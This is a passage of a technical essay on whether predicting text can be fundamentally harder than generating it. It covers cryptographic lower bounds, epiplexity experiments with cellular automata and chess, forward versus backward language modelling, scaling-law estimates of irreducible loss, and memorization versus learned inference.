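The guaranteed penalty is far larger for some other texts. A *pseudorandom generator* is a function G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers know how to build one from any one-way function. Mazor and colleagues studied the text (G(U), U), which a program produces by printing 2n bits of the generator's output and then the n-bit seed U. The seed determines the whole text, so the text's entropy is n bits. They proved that, for large n, every bounded predictor loses at least (1 − ε)n bits more than that, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. With a 1,000-bit seed, an ideal predictor loses 1,000 bits on the 3,000-bit text, while a bounded predictor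 loses nearly 2,000 bits or more, if n = 1,000 is large enough for the theorem to apply.

The proof uses the predictor as a test for randomness. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each of the first 2n bits gives the probability it assigns to the whole string. The probabilities of all 2²ⁿ strings add up to 1, so only a small share of truly random strings can get much more than the average, 1/2²ⁿ. But a predictor that beat the bound would have to give much more than that to a sizeable share of the generator's outputs. Anyone could then tell those outputs from coin tosses by checking the probability the predictor gave them.

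The guaranteed loss here falls entirely on the output of G, before the seed begins, so a program that never printed its seed would be just as hard to predict. In (f(X), X), by contrast, the penalty in the proof falls on x, which must be inferred from the f(x) printed before it.

Mazor and colleagues included the seed to show that a text can be easy to compress perfectly but infeasible to predict. A compressor that has the whole text can keep only the seed, which is the last n bits, and regenerate the rest later. No method compresses better on average. The paper also proves that good prediction and good compression are equivalent, to within 2 bits, if the compressor must keep its codes in the same alphabetical order as the texts. Texts with the same opening are neighbors in alphabetical order, so their codes form a single block, and a binary search for the two ends of that block gives the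 probability that opening should get. When Sutskever spoke of a network that compresses text very well, he was describing a compressor that meets this ordering requirement.

The text (f(X), X) becomes easy to produce token by token if x comes first. Arnon and colleagues show this with programs that may insert a token anywhere. Such a program writes x, then inserts f(x) in front of it, and needs no memory beyond the text itself. But they also prove that no fixed order makes the output of a pseudorandom generator feasible to produce token by token. Shlomi's point about texts that give effects before their causes does not cover this case. The cause here is the seed, and when a program prints only the generator's output, the seed appears nowhere in the text, so no reordering can put it first.

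### Writing with a private scratchpad

The same theorems limit what a model can write. A model whose only memory is the text on the page cannot print N, p, q with the right frequencies, because when it finishes N it has no record of any primes. Similarly, a model that plays Twenty Questions without first writing down an object has not chosen one. For each answer, it has to work out what share of the objects that fit its earlier answers would get a "yes". This is infeasible for some questions, such as whether a particular bit of the object's cryptographic hash is 1.

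A model with a private scratchpad can produce this text by writing p and q where the reader cannot see them, printing their product and then copying out the primes. Arnon and colleagues calculated that a program without private memory can closely imitate one that has k bits of it, using roughly 2ᵏ times the computation. Ten private bits therefore reduce the computation by a factor of at most about a thousand, which is not enough to make an infeasible text feasible. Storing the two primes in the example takes about 1,000 bits.

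The scratchpad does not help in the same way when a model predicts somebody else's text, because N is already given. If the model picked two primes itself, their product would almost certainly be a different number. It can use the scratchpad only to do more work on factoring N, which the theorems already allow for. Fortnow argues that written reasoning and the ability to run code let a network carry out any polynomial-time computation, so a model with both is still a bounded predictor as long as the total work stays polynomial.

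### How secure the assumptions are

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, as Mazor and colleagues point out, so it is unlikely to be easy. Cryptographers still build on the assumption that these functions exist, and most believe it.

Mazor and colleagues use a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby to show that the theorems would fail if one-way functions did not exist, even in a weaker form that is secure only at infinitely many input lengths. Every text that an efficient program can write would then have an efficient predictor whose distribution is very close to the true one. So for text written by efficient programs, prediction can be fundamentally harder than writing if and only if cryptography is possible.

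Assuming that factoring is hard is riskier than assuming that one-way functions exist. A large quantum computer could factor N quickly, but nobody knows how to use one to invert every candidate one-way function. Ordinary computers also keep getting better at factoring, and security experts have long advised against relying on 1,024-bit keys.

The N in the 512-bit example is about that size, so a well-equipped organization might be able to factor it. But a predictor would have to factor a new N for every line of a training text, which would still be far too much work. Factoring numbers of this size also wouldn't refute the proof's assumption, which concerns how fast the difficulty grows with the length of the primes. A program that printed longer primes would again produce text that is infeasible to predict.

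This dependence on length also limits what we can conclude from the theorems about real models. The theorems hold once n is large enough, but they give no threshold for a network of a given size. They also do not show how much ordinary writing contains anything like N, p, q.

### What a model can learn from infeasible tokens

Suppose a model trains on the output of a pseudorandom generator. An ideal predictor would lose only as many bits as the seed contains, so there is an enormous amount of loss to remove. But Fortnow proved that a bounded predictor can do no better, beyond a negligible amount, than to treat the text as coin tosses. More exactly, if its loss is no higher than that of a predictor that always gives even odds, then its own distribution must be nearly uniform. The divergence between the two shrinks faster than one over any power of n. (The theorem requires that the predictor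 never give any text an absurdly small probability, which the last step of a normal language model ensures.)

Log loss can again serve as a test. No efficient test can tell the generator's output from real coin tosses, so the predictor's average loss must be almost the same on both. On real coin tosses, any predictor that departs from even odds has a higher average loss than one that doesn't. So if a predictor does as well as even odds on the generator's output, its predictions can differ from even odds by only a negligible amount.

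So training on tokens that are infeasible to predict in this strong sense teaches a model nothing about how to predict them. Christiano's encrypted game of rock-paper-scissors is similar, because a slightly better codebreaker wins no more often. The comparison does not apply to the parts of the factoring text where division and Coppersmith's method greatly lower the loss, or to hashes of phrases that a model could guess.

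A much better bounded predictor can also exist when training cannot be expected to find it. In Fortnow's example, a program encrypts random messages with a cipher such as AES, using the same secret key every time, and prints each encrypted message followed by the original. A network with the key stored in its weights could decrypt each message and predict the original perfectly. But an efficient training method that found those weights from examples would have broken the cipher. A network therefore cannot always learn to reach its lowest possible loss, even with unlimited examples of the text.

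### What minimizing the loss can achieve

Cao and Vempala ask what must be true of a model that has the lowest possible loss for its size. They studied recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a set of internal values forward. A second network receives the true opening of a document and the next k tokens, which come from either the author or the model, and classifies those tokens as the author's or the model's. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it flags the model's tokens as the model's and how often it wrongly flags the author's.

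They proved that minimizing next-token loss is enough to produce a model against which no judge of a given size and running time has an advantage greater than a chosen ε. Nobody has to build the judges or know what they test for. The required model size grows only polynomially with the size of the judges, k and 1/ε, and does not depend on document length.

The proof works by using any successful judge to improve the model. If a judge has an advantage of α, one can multiply the model's probability for every continuation the judge flags by e⁻ᵅ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Doing this for successive blocks of k tokens lowers the average loss by at least α²/4k nats per token. The improved model is somewhat larger because it has to contain the judge. So if a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss by ε²/4k, no judge can have an advantage above ε.

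Such improvements cannot go on forever, because the loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below the entropy. If the starting size is picked at random from a large enough range, the first network has a 90 percent chance of already satisfying the condition, and training one slightly larger network is enough to confirm it.

The guaranteed reductions in loss can be tiny. For a judge that looks at 10 tokens and has an advantage of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 0.00025 nats per token. So a fault that is easy to notice may barely raise the average loss, even though removing it may require the model to learn something substantial.

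A small judge can check whether two primes multiply to N, so the theorem implies that a model no small judge can catch must complete N with the right factors. This is consistent with the factoring proof because the theorem keeps the size of the network polynomial but allows its running time to grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala give factoring as an example where this exponential growth seems unavoidable.

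The improved network in their construction uses the extra time for brute-force search. To compute one next-token probability, it runs through every possible continuation of k tokens and has the judge evaluate each one. The construction shows only that a network of a certain size can reach a certain loss, and the best network of that size might reach it by some other method. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds the best network. Cao and Vempala expect that, for some kinds of text, the network could replace the full enumeration with a shortcut such as dynamic programming, which solves overlapping subproblems once and reuses the answers.

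## Training experiments with data of known origin

The theorems about bounded predictors don't establish how well a particular network will predict a particular text. To find out, researchers train small networks on the output of programs they wrote themselves. Each program, called a *generator*, takes the place of the author. Because the researchers know exactly how the generator works, they can usually calculate the entropy of its text and see how much a better predictor could reduce a network's loss.

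Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, did this with products of primes. Their generator picks two primes below 100,000 and prints the smaller one (p), the larger one (q) and then the product. They used transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with about 400 million parameters. One was trained to read the lines forwards and the other to read them backwards, so the second saw the product first and then had to predict q and finally p. These are the average losses in nats:

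| | p | q | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, read forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Entropy, read backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. The backward model learned to divide, since its loss on p was almost zero once it had seen the product and q. But seeing the product hardly helped it predict q.

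Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of factoring, and suggest that a network of reasonable size probably can't represent the missing step. But the products have at most ten digits, and a laptop can factor one in an instant by trying all 9,592 primes below 100,000. The network failed at something a short, fast program can do, so the result is better evidence about what transformers learn easily than about cryptography.

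### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

A network's loss doesn't show how much it had to learn to get there. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose you want to send somebody a dataset X in two parts. First you send a program P that assigns probabilities to data. Then you send the data itself, encoded with those probabilities, which takes about log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest expected total:

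|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over possible datasets. The *epiplexity* of X is |P*|, the length of the best program. The *time-bounded entropy* of X is the value of the second term for that program. It measures how much of the data still looks random to an observer with this much computing time.

For example, say a dataset has a million tokens. A 100-bit program predicts it with a loss of 1 bit per token, for a total of 1,000,100 bits. A 50,000-bit program gets the loss down to 0.9 bits per token, for a total of 950,000. If these are the only candidates, the longer program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 900,000. With only 100,000 tokens, the shorter program would have the smaller total, because the longer one would save just 10,000 bits on the data. More data can therefore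 justify learning more structure.

A simple repeating pattern scores low on both measures. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues proved that the same holds for the output of a pseudorandom generator when the observer is limited to polynomial time.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the experiments used transformers of many sizes and estimated how many bits it takes to describe each one after training. The simpler estimate comes from the loss curve and treats training as a way to send data. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch of data using the current network, and then both train on that batch. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the trained network from the total bits sent gives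 an estimate of the bits needed to describe the network. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small if the loss drops at once or never drops, and large if it keeps falling for a long time.

This estimate is a rule of thumb, because subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give an upper limit on the difference. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that the expected area does limit the description length of a trained network, but only if the network fits its training data almost perfectly. A language model that reads each text once fits its data far less closely.

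The more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a student network on samples that a teacher network selects from the student's own output. Only the selections count towards the length of the description, and at each step they add roughly the divergence of the student from the teacher. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Requential Coding* that the method gives a recipe for rebuilding the student, which the area under the curve does not. In the epiplexity experiments, the area was typically several times larger than the requential estimate, but the two measures gave similar rankings of the datasets.

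Both methods describe networks that somebody managed to train. A much shorter program might predict the same data equally well.

### Rule 30 forwards and backwards

Many of the experiments by Finzi and colleagues use elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule gives every cell a new value that depends on its old value and those of its two neighbors. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Rule 30 is

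new value = L XOR (C OR R)

where C is the cell, L and R are its left and right neighbors, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for eight steps on random rows and trained transformers on pairs of starting and final rows. The loss fell to the entropy when the starting row came first, but stayed above it at the row lengths they tested when the final row came first. They describe rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function, so they present the experiment as a small version of the cryptographic theorems.

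A short program can undo rule 30 when it has the complete row. The formula rearranges to L = new value XOR (C OR R), so a guess at two adjacent cells of the previous row determines the next cell to the left, then the one after that, and so on around the row (its two ends are joined). There are only four such guesses, so each row has at most four possible predecessors, and undoing eight steps leaves at most 4⁸ = 65,536 starting rows, however long the row is. The transformer had to do the equivalent without writing down the seven rows in between. Its failure shows a difference between the two directions for this kind of network, but the theorems about one-way functions don't explain it.

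### Inferring what the generator left out

To imitate Sutskever's murder mystery, Finzi and colleagues wrote generators with information the predictor lacks. One generator draws a random row of 32 cells, runs rule 30 for four steps, and prints the starting row with the first h cells missing, followed by the complete final row. It never has to work out the missing cells because it drew them.

A predictor that sees the starting row with h cells missing has 2ʰ possible starting rows to consider. It can run the rule on each one and drop the candidates that disagree with the final row as its cells appear. Its total loss is then about h bits, one for each missing cell. The loss is higher if the predictor ignores the connection between the cells. A cell's influence spreads by one place in each direction per step, so five missing cells can leave 13 cells of the final row uncertain, and even odds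 on all of them would give a loss of 13 bits.

For each h from 0 to 5, the transformer's loss eventually fell to h bits, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues note that one would expect this if the network had learned to test all 2ʰ candidates. That explanation is an inference from the training curves, which another method could also produce. If the trend continued, a network of this kind would in practice never learn to fill in thirty missing cells, although generating the data would be no harder.

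The measured epiplexity also rose with h. But a programmer could write the elimination procedure in a few lines, and for h = 5 it would only have to test 32 candidates. The increase therefore measures how much more a transformer had to learn, while the shortest fast predictor may hardly grow. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cover only one type of network and training method, though they don't expect this to change the ranking of datasets that differ clearly.

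The second generator produces a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table gives the probabilities of what follows each of the eight symbols. For every sequence, the generator draws a new random table, prints it with the entries for h of the symbols missing, and then uses the full table to produce the sequence.

The predictor can look up the current symbol's entries when they are visible, but has to estimate them from the sequence so far when they are missing. Suppose the entries for symbol C are missing, and C has appeared ten times, followed by A six of those times. If every set of probabilities was equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (6 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 39 percent, of following C the next time it appears. The generator doesn't need to make this estimate because it has the complete table.

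When some of the table's entries were missing and others were visible, the transformer first learned to use the visible entries and later learned to estimate the missing ones. Its loss fell to the level that requires both methods. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when the whole table was visible or missing. This is the cleanest of the experiments because the loss can reach the entropy only through an inference that the generator never makes, and a small network learned that inference from training on prediction alone. The inference is easy, however, since it requires only counting.

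Random-number generators provide a harder example. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the previous one with the formula xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m, where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found that transformers can predict such sequences for values of a and c that they never saw in training, and that the networks learn to factor m, which the generator never does.

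Factoring helps because a predictor that uses the factors of m can get part of each number from short cycles. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence starting from 1 runs 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Since 16 is divisible by 2 and 4, the remainders after division by 2 alternate between 1 and 0, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, extended this to generators that scramble their internal state before printing anything. Their networks could predict new sequences even when the generator printed only one bit at a time. When m was about a million or more, however, training succeeded only if it included sequences with smaller m. As in Fortnow's cipher example, a good predictor may exist even if training on the hard examples alone won't find it.

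### Shortcuts in place of simulation

A predictor can have trouble even when no information is hidden and the text follows the order in which the generator worked. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The loss fell almost at once for rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, but it never fell for rule 30, although a program can get the answer with 64 × 48 = 3,072 lookups in a table of eight entries. Yudkowsky's point about the author having more time applies here, because the generator can go through the steps one after another, while the transformer has to start giving the answer after a fixed number of layers.

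Rule 54 was in between. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. This rule produces small patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A predictor can skip many intermediate steps if it stores how far a glider travels and what each collision produces. But storing these facts for many patterns makes its program longer than one that just applies the rule.

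Finzi and colleagues tested this idea by running rule 54 for 64 steps and training transformers to predict the final row. Some models predicted it directly, while others predicted intermediate rows first. Of the latter, only the models that predicted 16 rows, spaced four steps apart, ever achieved a shorter total description than the direct models. With little computation, the direct models had the shortest total description, and their epiplexity grew as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the 16-row models suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned to simulate the rule, which takes only a short program.

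The drop in epiplexity fits that explanation well, but the evidence that the direct models learned about gliders is indirect, since it comes from loss and description length. The 16-row models also had both more computation and help finding the rule, because their training data included the intermediate rows. Finzi and colleagues regard the case as unusual. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, because simulating the world that produced the data is far out of reach.

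### How much longer the predictor's program can be

Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no general limit on how much more structure a predictor may need than the generator contains. More exactly, they think it likely that for every constant c, some efficient generator G produces output whose epiplexity exceeds |G| + c, even if the predictor may run somewhat longer than G.

They have not proved this, but they did prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some texts grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This bound grows very slowly, and the generators in the proof themselves contain a long secret key, so the theorem doesn't show that the predictor's program has to be longer than the generator's.

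The conjecture depends on the time limit. With unlimited time, a predictor could run the generator on every possible random input, keep the runs that match the text so far, and count how often each continuation comes next. That program would be only slightly longer than the generator.

### Chess games with the final board first

Finzi and colleagues studied these questions with chess games from the website Lichess, which are closer to text that people produce. They wrote each game in two ways, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the board position first. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the final position from the moves, but a model that sees the position first has to predict a series of moves that leads to it.

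The models had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and were trained on up to about 5 billion tokens. With enough computation, the board-first games had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, which means they were harder to predict but the models also learned more from them. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because small models learned only surface statistics that the two versions share.

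Finzi and colleagues tested whether the additional structure was useful by further training 10-million-parameter models of both kinds on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, which require finding the best move, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

They conclude that predicting the moves from the board forces a model to represent positions in more depth. That's plausible, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the evaluation task, the model is shown a board and has to give what follows it, which is the same order as in the board-first games. The puzzles are sequences of moves, which suits the other model better. An evaluation task that gave the moves instead of the board would help separate the two explanations.

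Later work is mixed on whether such structure transfers to other tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the epiplexity of the text and average accuracy on seven tests. This is weak evidence because there are only five data points. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models on the output of cellular automata before any ordinary text, which improved their later language modeling by up to 6 percent. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that models gradually lose what they learned from synthetic data once training on natural language begins.

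### Ordinary text read backwards

Comparing forward and backward prediction of English allows a controlled comparison, even though nobody has the program that generated English. The chain rule works from either end of a text, so the entropy is the same in both directions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted this in 1951. When he had people guess letters, they found going backwards much harder but scored only slightly worse.

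Papadopoulos and colleagues trained matching transformers to predict either the next token or the previous one. At 405 million parameters, the forward model's loss on English was 2.880 nats per token and the backward model's was 2.902, or 0.76 percent higher. For French the difference was 2.65 percent. The backward model had the higher loss in every language they tested. The gap also appeared in two older types of network once these were large enough, and it remained when they built the token vocabulary from reversed text.

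The differences grew with the size of the model and with the amount of text it could process at once. The smallest French models differed by only 0.15 percent, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards. This suggests that the gap comes from connections between distant parts of a text, which small models can't use in either direction.

The entropy is the same in both directions, so at least 0.022 nats per token of the backward model's loss on English must be divergence, or about 32 bits per thousand tokens. That is small on average, though a few tokens could be much harder to predict backwards.

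Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that languages developed to be easy to learn in the forward direction. In their toy model, each output bit depends on only a few input bits. In the reverse mapping, each bit usually depends on many others, and such mappings were harder for their networks to learn. This shows how a gap between the two directions could arise without anything as hard as factoring, but it is far from explaining the gap in English.

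*LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens. The backward models again learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. The larger backward model solved 1.7 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 16.8 percent for its forward counterpart, even though the test reversed the questions and worked examples to suit the backward model. Yin and colleagues explain the higher loss by saying that the text before a token is, on average, more informative about it than the text after it. This can be true only of the information a limited model extracts, because for an ideal predictor the chain rule makes the two averages equal over a whole text.

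Transformers' higher loss on backward text may come partly from the networks themselves. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) trained transformers on artificial mappings with known entropy and no resemblance to language. They learned the forward mappings better than the inverse ones, by 1.16 nats in one setting, and the gap was far larger than for a simpler kind of network trained on the same data. Higher loss on backward text therefore doesn't directly measure how much additional inference the text requires.

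## How much of the training loss rewards hard inference

Researchers can calculate the entropy of text from their own generators, but not of books and web pages. For those, they train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to the losses and estimate where it would level out. This shows roughly how much loss is left to remove. They can't tell from this estimate whether removing that loss takes hard inference, or whether training would produce a model that can do it.

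### The scaling law

The curve that most researchers use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/Nᵃ is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss due to limited training data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these exponents, halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

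Hoffmann and colleagues identified E with the "entropy of natural text". Some later papers do the same, including *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which defines E as the entropy of the process that generated the data.

Their coefficients have mostly been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The correction reduces the estimated room for improvement. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, like DeepMind's Chinchilla, the original fit puts the loss 0.23 nats above E, and the corrected fit puts it 0.16 nats above.

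### Why E is not a measurement of entropy

Changing the formula can move E much further than correcting the fit did. In the original formula, extra training data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, dropped this assumption by raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ + E

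With k = 1, this is the old formula. When they fitted k to the data, they got values between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two main datasets, and E fell sharply on both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that E also depends on how one counts parameters, for example whether the count includes the table that turns tokens into numbers.

| Source | What changed | E before | E after |
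|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same formula, better fit | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* | A constant added to every parameter count | 1.57 | 1.90 |
| Videau and colleagues, public dataset | New formula | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, own training runs | New formula | 1.75 | 1.14 |

(The datasets differ, so only the change within each row means anything.)

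The new formula also predicted the losses of larger models better, so one can't dismiss its lower values of E as a bad fit. But Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the text in the public dataset has almost no entropy. None of their training runs was large enough for the loss to level out. Over the range they tested, a term that shrinks very slowly looks much like a constant, so one can't tell from the data how much of the loss belongs to each.

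Keeping the old formula doesn't solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reanalyzed four published sets of training runs. For each set, they found two fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one, but whose estimates of the computation needed to reach a certain loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the old formula, fitted to 81 smaller runs, mispredicted the losses of seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average. That error is about equal to Chinchilla's entire removable loss under the corrected fit.

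*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives one of the newest estimates of the entropy of text, 0.593 bits per byte. The best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base from 2025, reached a loss of 0.638. If the estimate is right, a better predictor could remove only about 7 percent of that loss. The 0.638 is a firm upper limit on the entropy, but the 0.593 is an extrapolation, and the true entropy could be well below it.

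Even a perfect fit would show only the loss that models of this kind are approaching. If part of the text came from a pseudorandom generator, for example, E would include that part's whole length, because by Fortnow's theorem every model would predict it best by treating it as coin tosses. E would also include the loss from any inference that none of the tested models had begun to make, because the missing inference would add the same amount to every measured loss.

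E also depends on how much of the text the model can see. The two figures in bits per byte are for a context of 512 bytes, roughly ninety English words. With only that much context, most of the clues in a detective novel are out of view, so the murderer's name counts as unpredictable.

### What a rare inference is worth

A gap of 0.044 bits per byte adds up to about 22,000 bits over a novel of 500,000 bytes. Picking the murderer out of six equally likely suspects reduces the loss by about 2.6 bits. A great many difficult inferences could therefore contribute to the removable loss, even if most of it has nothing to do with them.

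The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on some hard inference, and that a model able to make the inference saves 6 bits on each such token. Its average loss falls by

6 / 100,000 = 0.00006 bits per token

This saving is about 700 times smaller than the standard error of E in the corrected fit, so nobody would notice it on a scaling curve. But a training run of 15 trillion tokens would include 150 million of these tokens, for a total saving of 900 million bits.

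In the accounting behind epiplexity, a mechanism is worth adding to a predictor if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves. At 16 bits per parameter, a saving of 900 million bits would justify adding about 56 million parameters. That is a large mechanism for one kind of inference, so rarity alone doesn't keep an ability from being worth learning.

Training uses *gradient descent*, which doesn't calculate this sum. It repeatedly works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of text, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch of 4 million tokens would contain about 40 of these tokens. If a tiny change makes the model slightly better at the inference, those 40 tokens push the parameters toward that change in every batch, and the effect can build up over many thousands of batches. If no tiny change helps, the 900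 million bits have no effect on training.

### Rewards that training may never reach

Take a text that gives the hash of a random 20-bit number, followed by the number. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible numbers, so a predictor that can't make use of the hash loses 20 bits. A better predictor could hash candidates itself and compare the results with the hash in the text. Assume that no two numbers have the same hash. If the predictor tests K candidates, it finds the number with probability K/2²⁰ and then loses nothing. Otherwise it gives equal probability to all the candidates it hasn't tested. Its expected loss is

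(1 − K/2²⁰) × log₂(2²⁰ − K)

| Candidates tested | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) | 19.98 |
| 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) | 19.33 |
| 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) | 14.69 |
| 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) | 9.5 |

A predictor that tests a thousand candidates does a lot of computation to reduce its loss by 0.02 bits. Learning to test even one candidate is harder still, because the network has to compute the hash exactly. One early mistake produces an unrelated string, so a nearly correct circuit doesn't reduce the loss. The full ability would reduce it by up to 20 bits, but small changes to the parameters don't lead to that ability.

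In the detective novel with six suspects, unlike with the hash, partial understanding lowers the loss. If the model understands only one clue, say that the gardener was abroad that week, it can rule out one suspect, and its loss on the name falls from 2.58 bits to 2.32. Ruling out more suspects lowers it to 2, then 1.58, then 1, and finally 0, with each elimination reducing the loss by more than the last. Arithmetic gives partial credit too. The sizes of two numbers roughly determine the first digit of their product, and their last digits determine its last digit. Most inferences about people and events are probably more like these cases than like the hash.

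Researchers who study learning without partial credit often use a problem called *sparse parity*. Each example is a row of n random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd. The learner isn't told which k bits matter. A predictor that has found all but one of them still does no better than chance, because the remaining bit changes the answer half the time.

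In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent can learn this problem when k is small. The loss stays at chance level for a long time and then drops abruptly. During the flat stretch, the relevant bits affect the updates slightly more than the others do, and this difference gradually builds up in the weights. Barak and colleagues called this *hidden progress*.

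A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that training has stalled. But the hidden signal weakens quickly as k grows, and the number of training steps needed grows roughly as nᵏ. Fifty bits contain 19,600 sets of three and about 10 billion sets of ten. A network could learn the three-bit problem easily and in practice never learn the ten-bit one, even though the solutions are equally simple to state.

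Easier examples can help a network learn harder ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained small transformers on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths and scored them only on the final answer. The networks learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. This doesn't show that they needed the short ones, but Tao and Barkeshli's networks did need easier examples before they could learn the harder random-number generators. Human writing contains easy versions of most problems, so training on it may produce abilities that training on the hard cases alone would not.

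### Memorization as a cheaper way to lower the loss

A network could also predict the 20-bit numbers by storing a table of about 21 million bits that pairs every hash with its number. Each stored pair lowers the expected loss as much as testing one more candidate does. The full table could lower the loss by all 20 bits without the network computing a hash or learning anything about inverting hash functions. With 256-bit numbers, no table could hold more than a tiny fraction of the pairs.

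*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, describes this competition between storing answers and computing them. Gwern estimates that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take, so storing them is at first the easier way to lower the loss. But there are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000 and a trillion sums of two numbers below a million. Once the training text contains enough different sums, the general method takes less space than storing them all.

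A model in pretraining processes most texts only about once, so memorizing a passage helps only if the passage appears again. Some passages do, such as software licenses and famous quotations. Suppose a quotation appears 10,000 times in the training text, and a model that has memorized it saves 150 bits each time. If storing the quotation takes about 150 bits, the model saves 10,000 times as many bits as it uses. Suppose the mechanism for the rare inference takes 100 million bits and saves 900 million, which is only nine times as many. A network with limited capacity will have a lower loss if it stores the quotation and leaves out the mechanism. In a larger network with room for both, adding the mechanism lowers the loss further.

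In small experiments, networks that had already memorized their training examples sometimes learned the underlying rule late in training, a change researchers call *grokking*. One explanation is that developers usually add a penalty for large weights, which favors a compact rule over a long list of answers. According to Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, Gwern has since argued that current models generalize less well than people because they have not grokked their core subjects. If this conjecture is right, their low loss still depends too much on stored answers.

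### Which tokens improve

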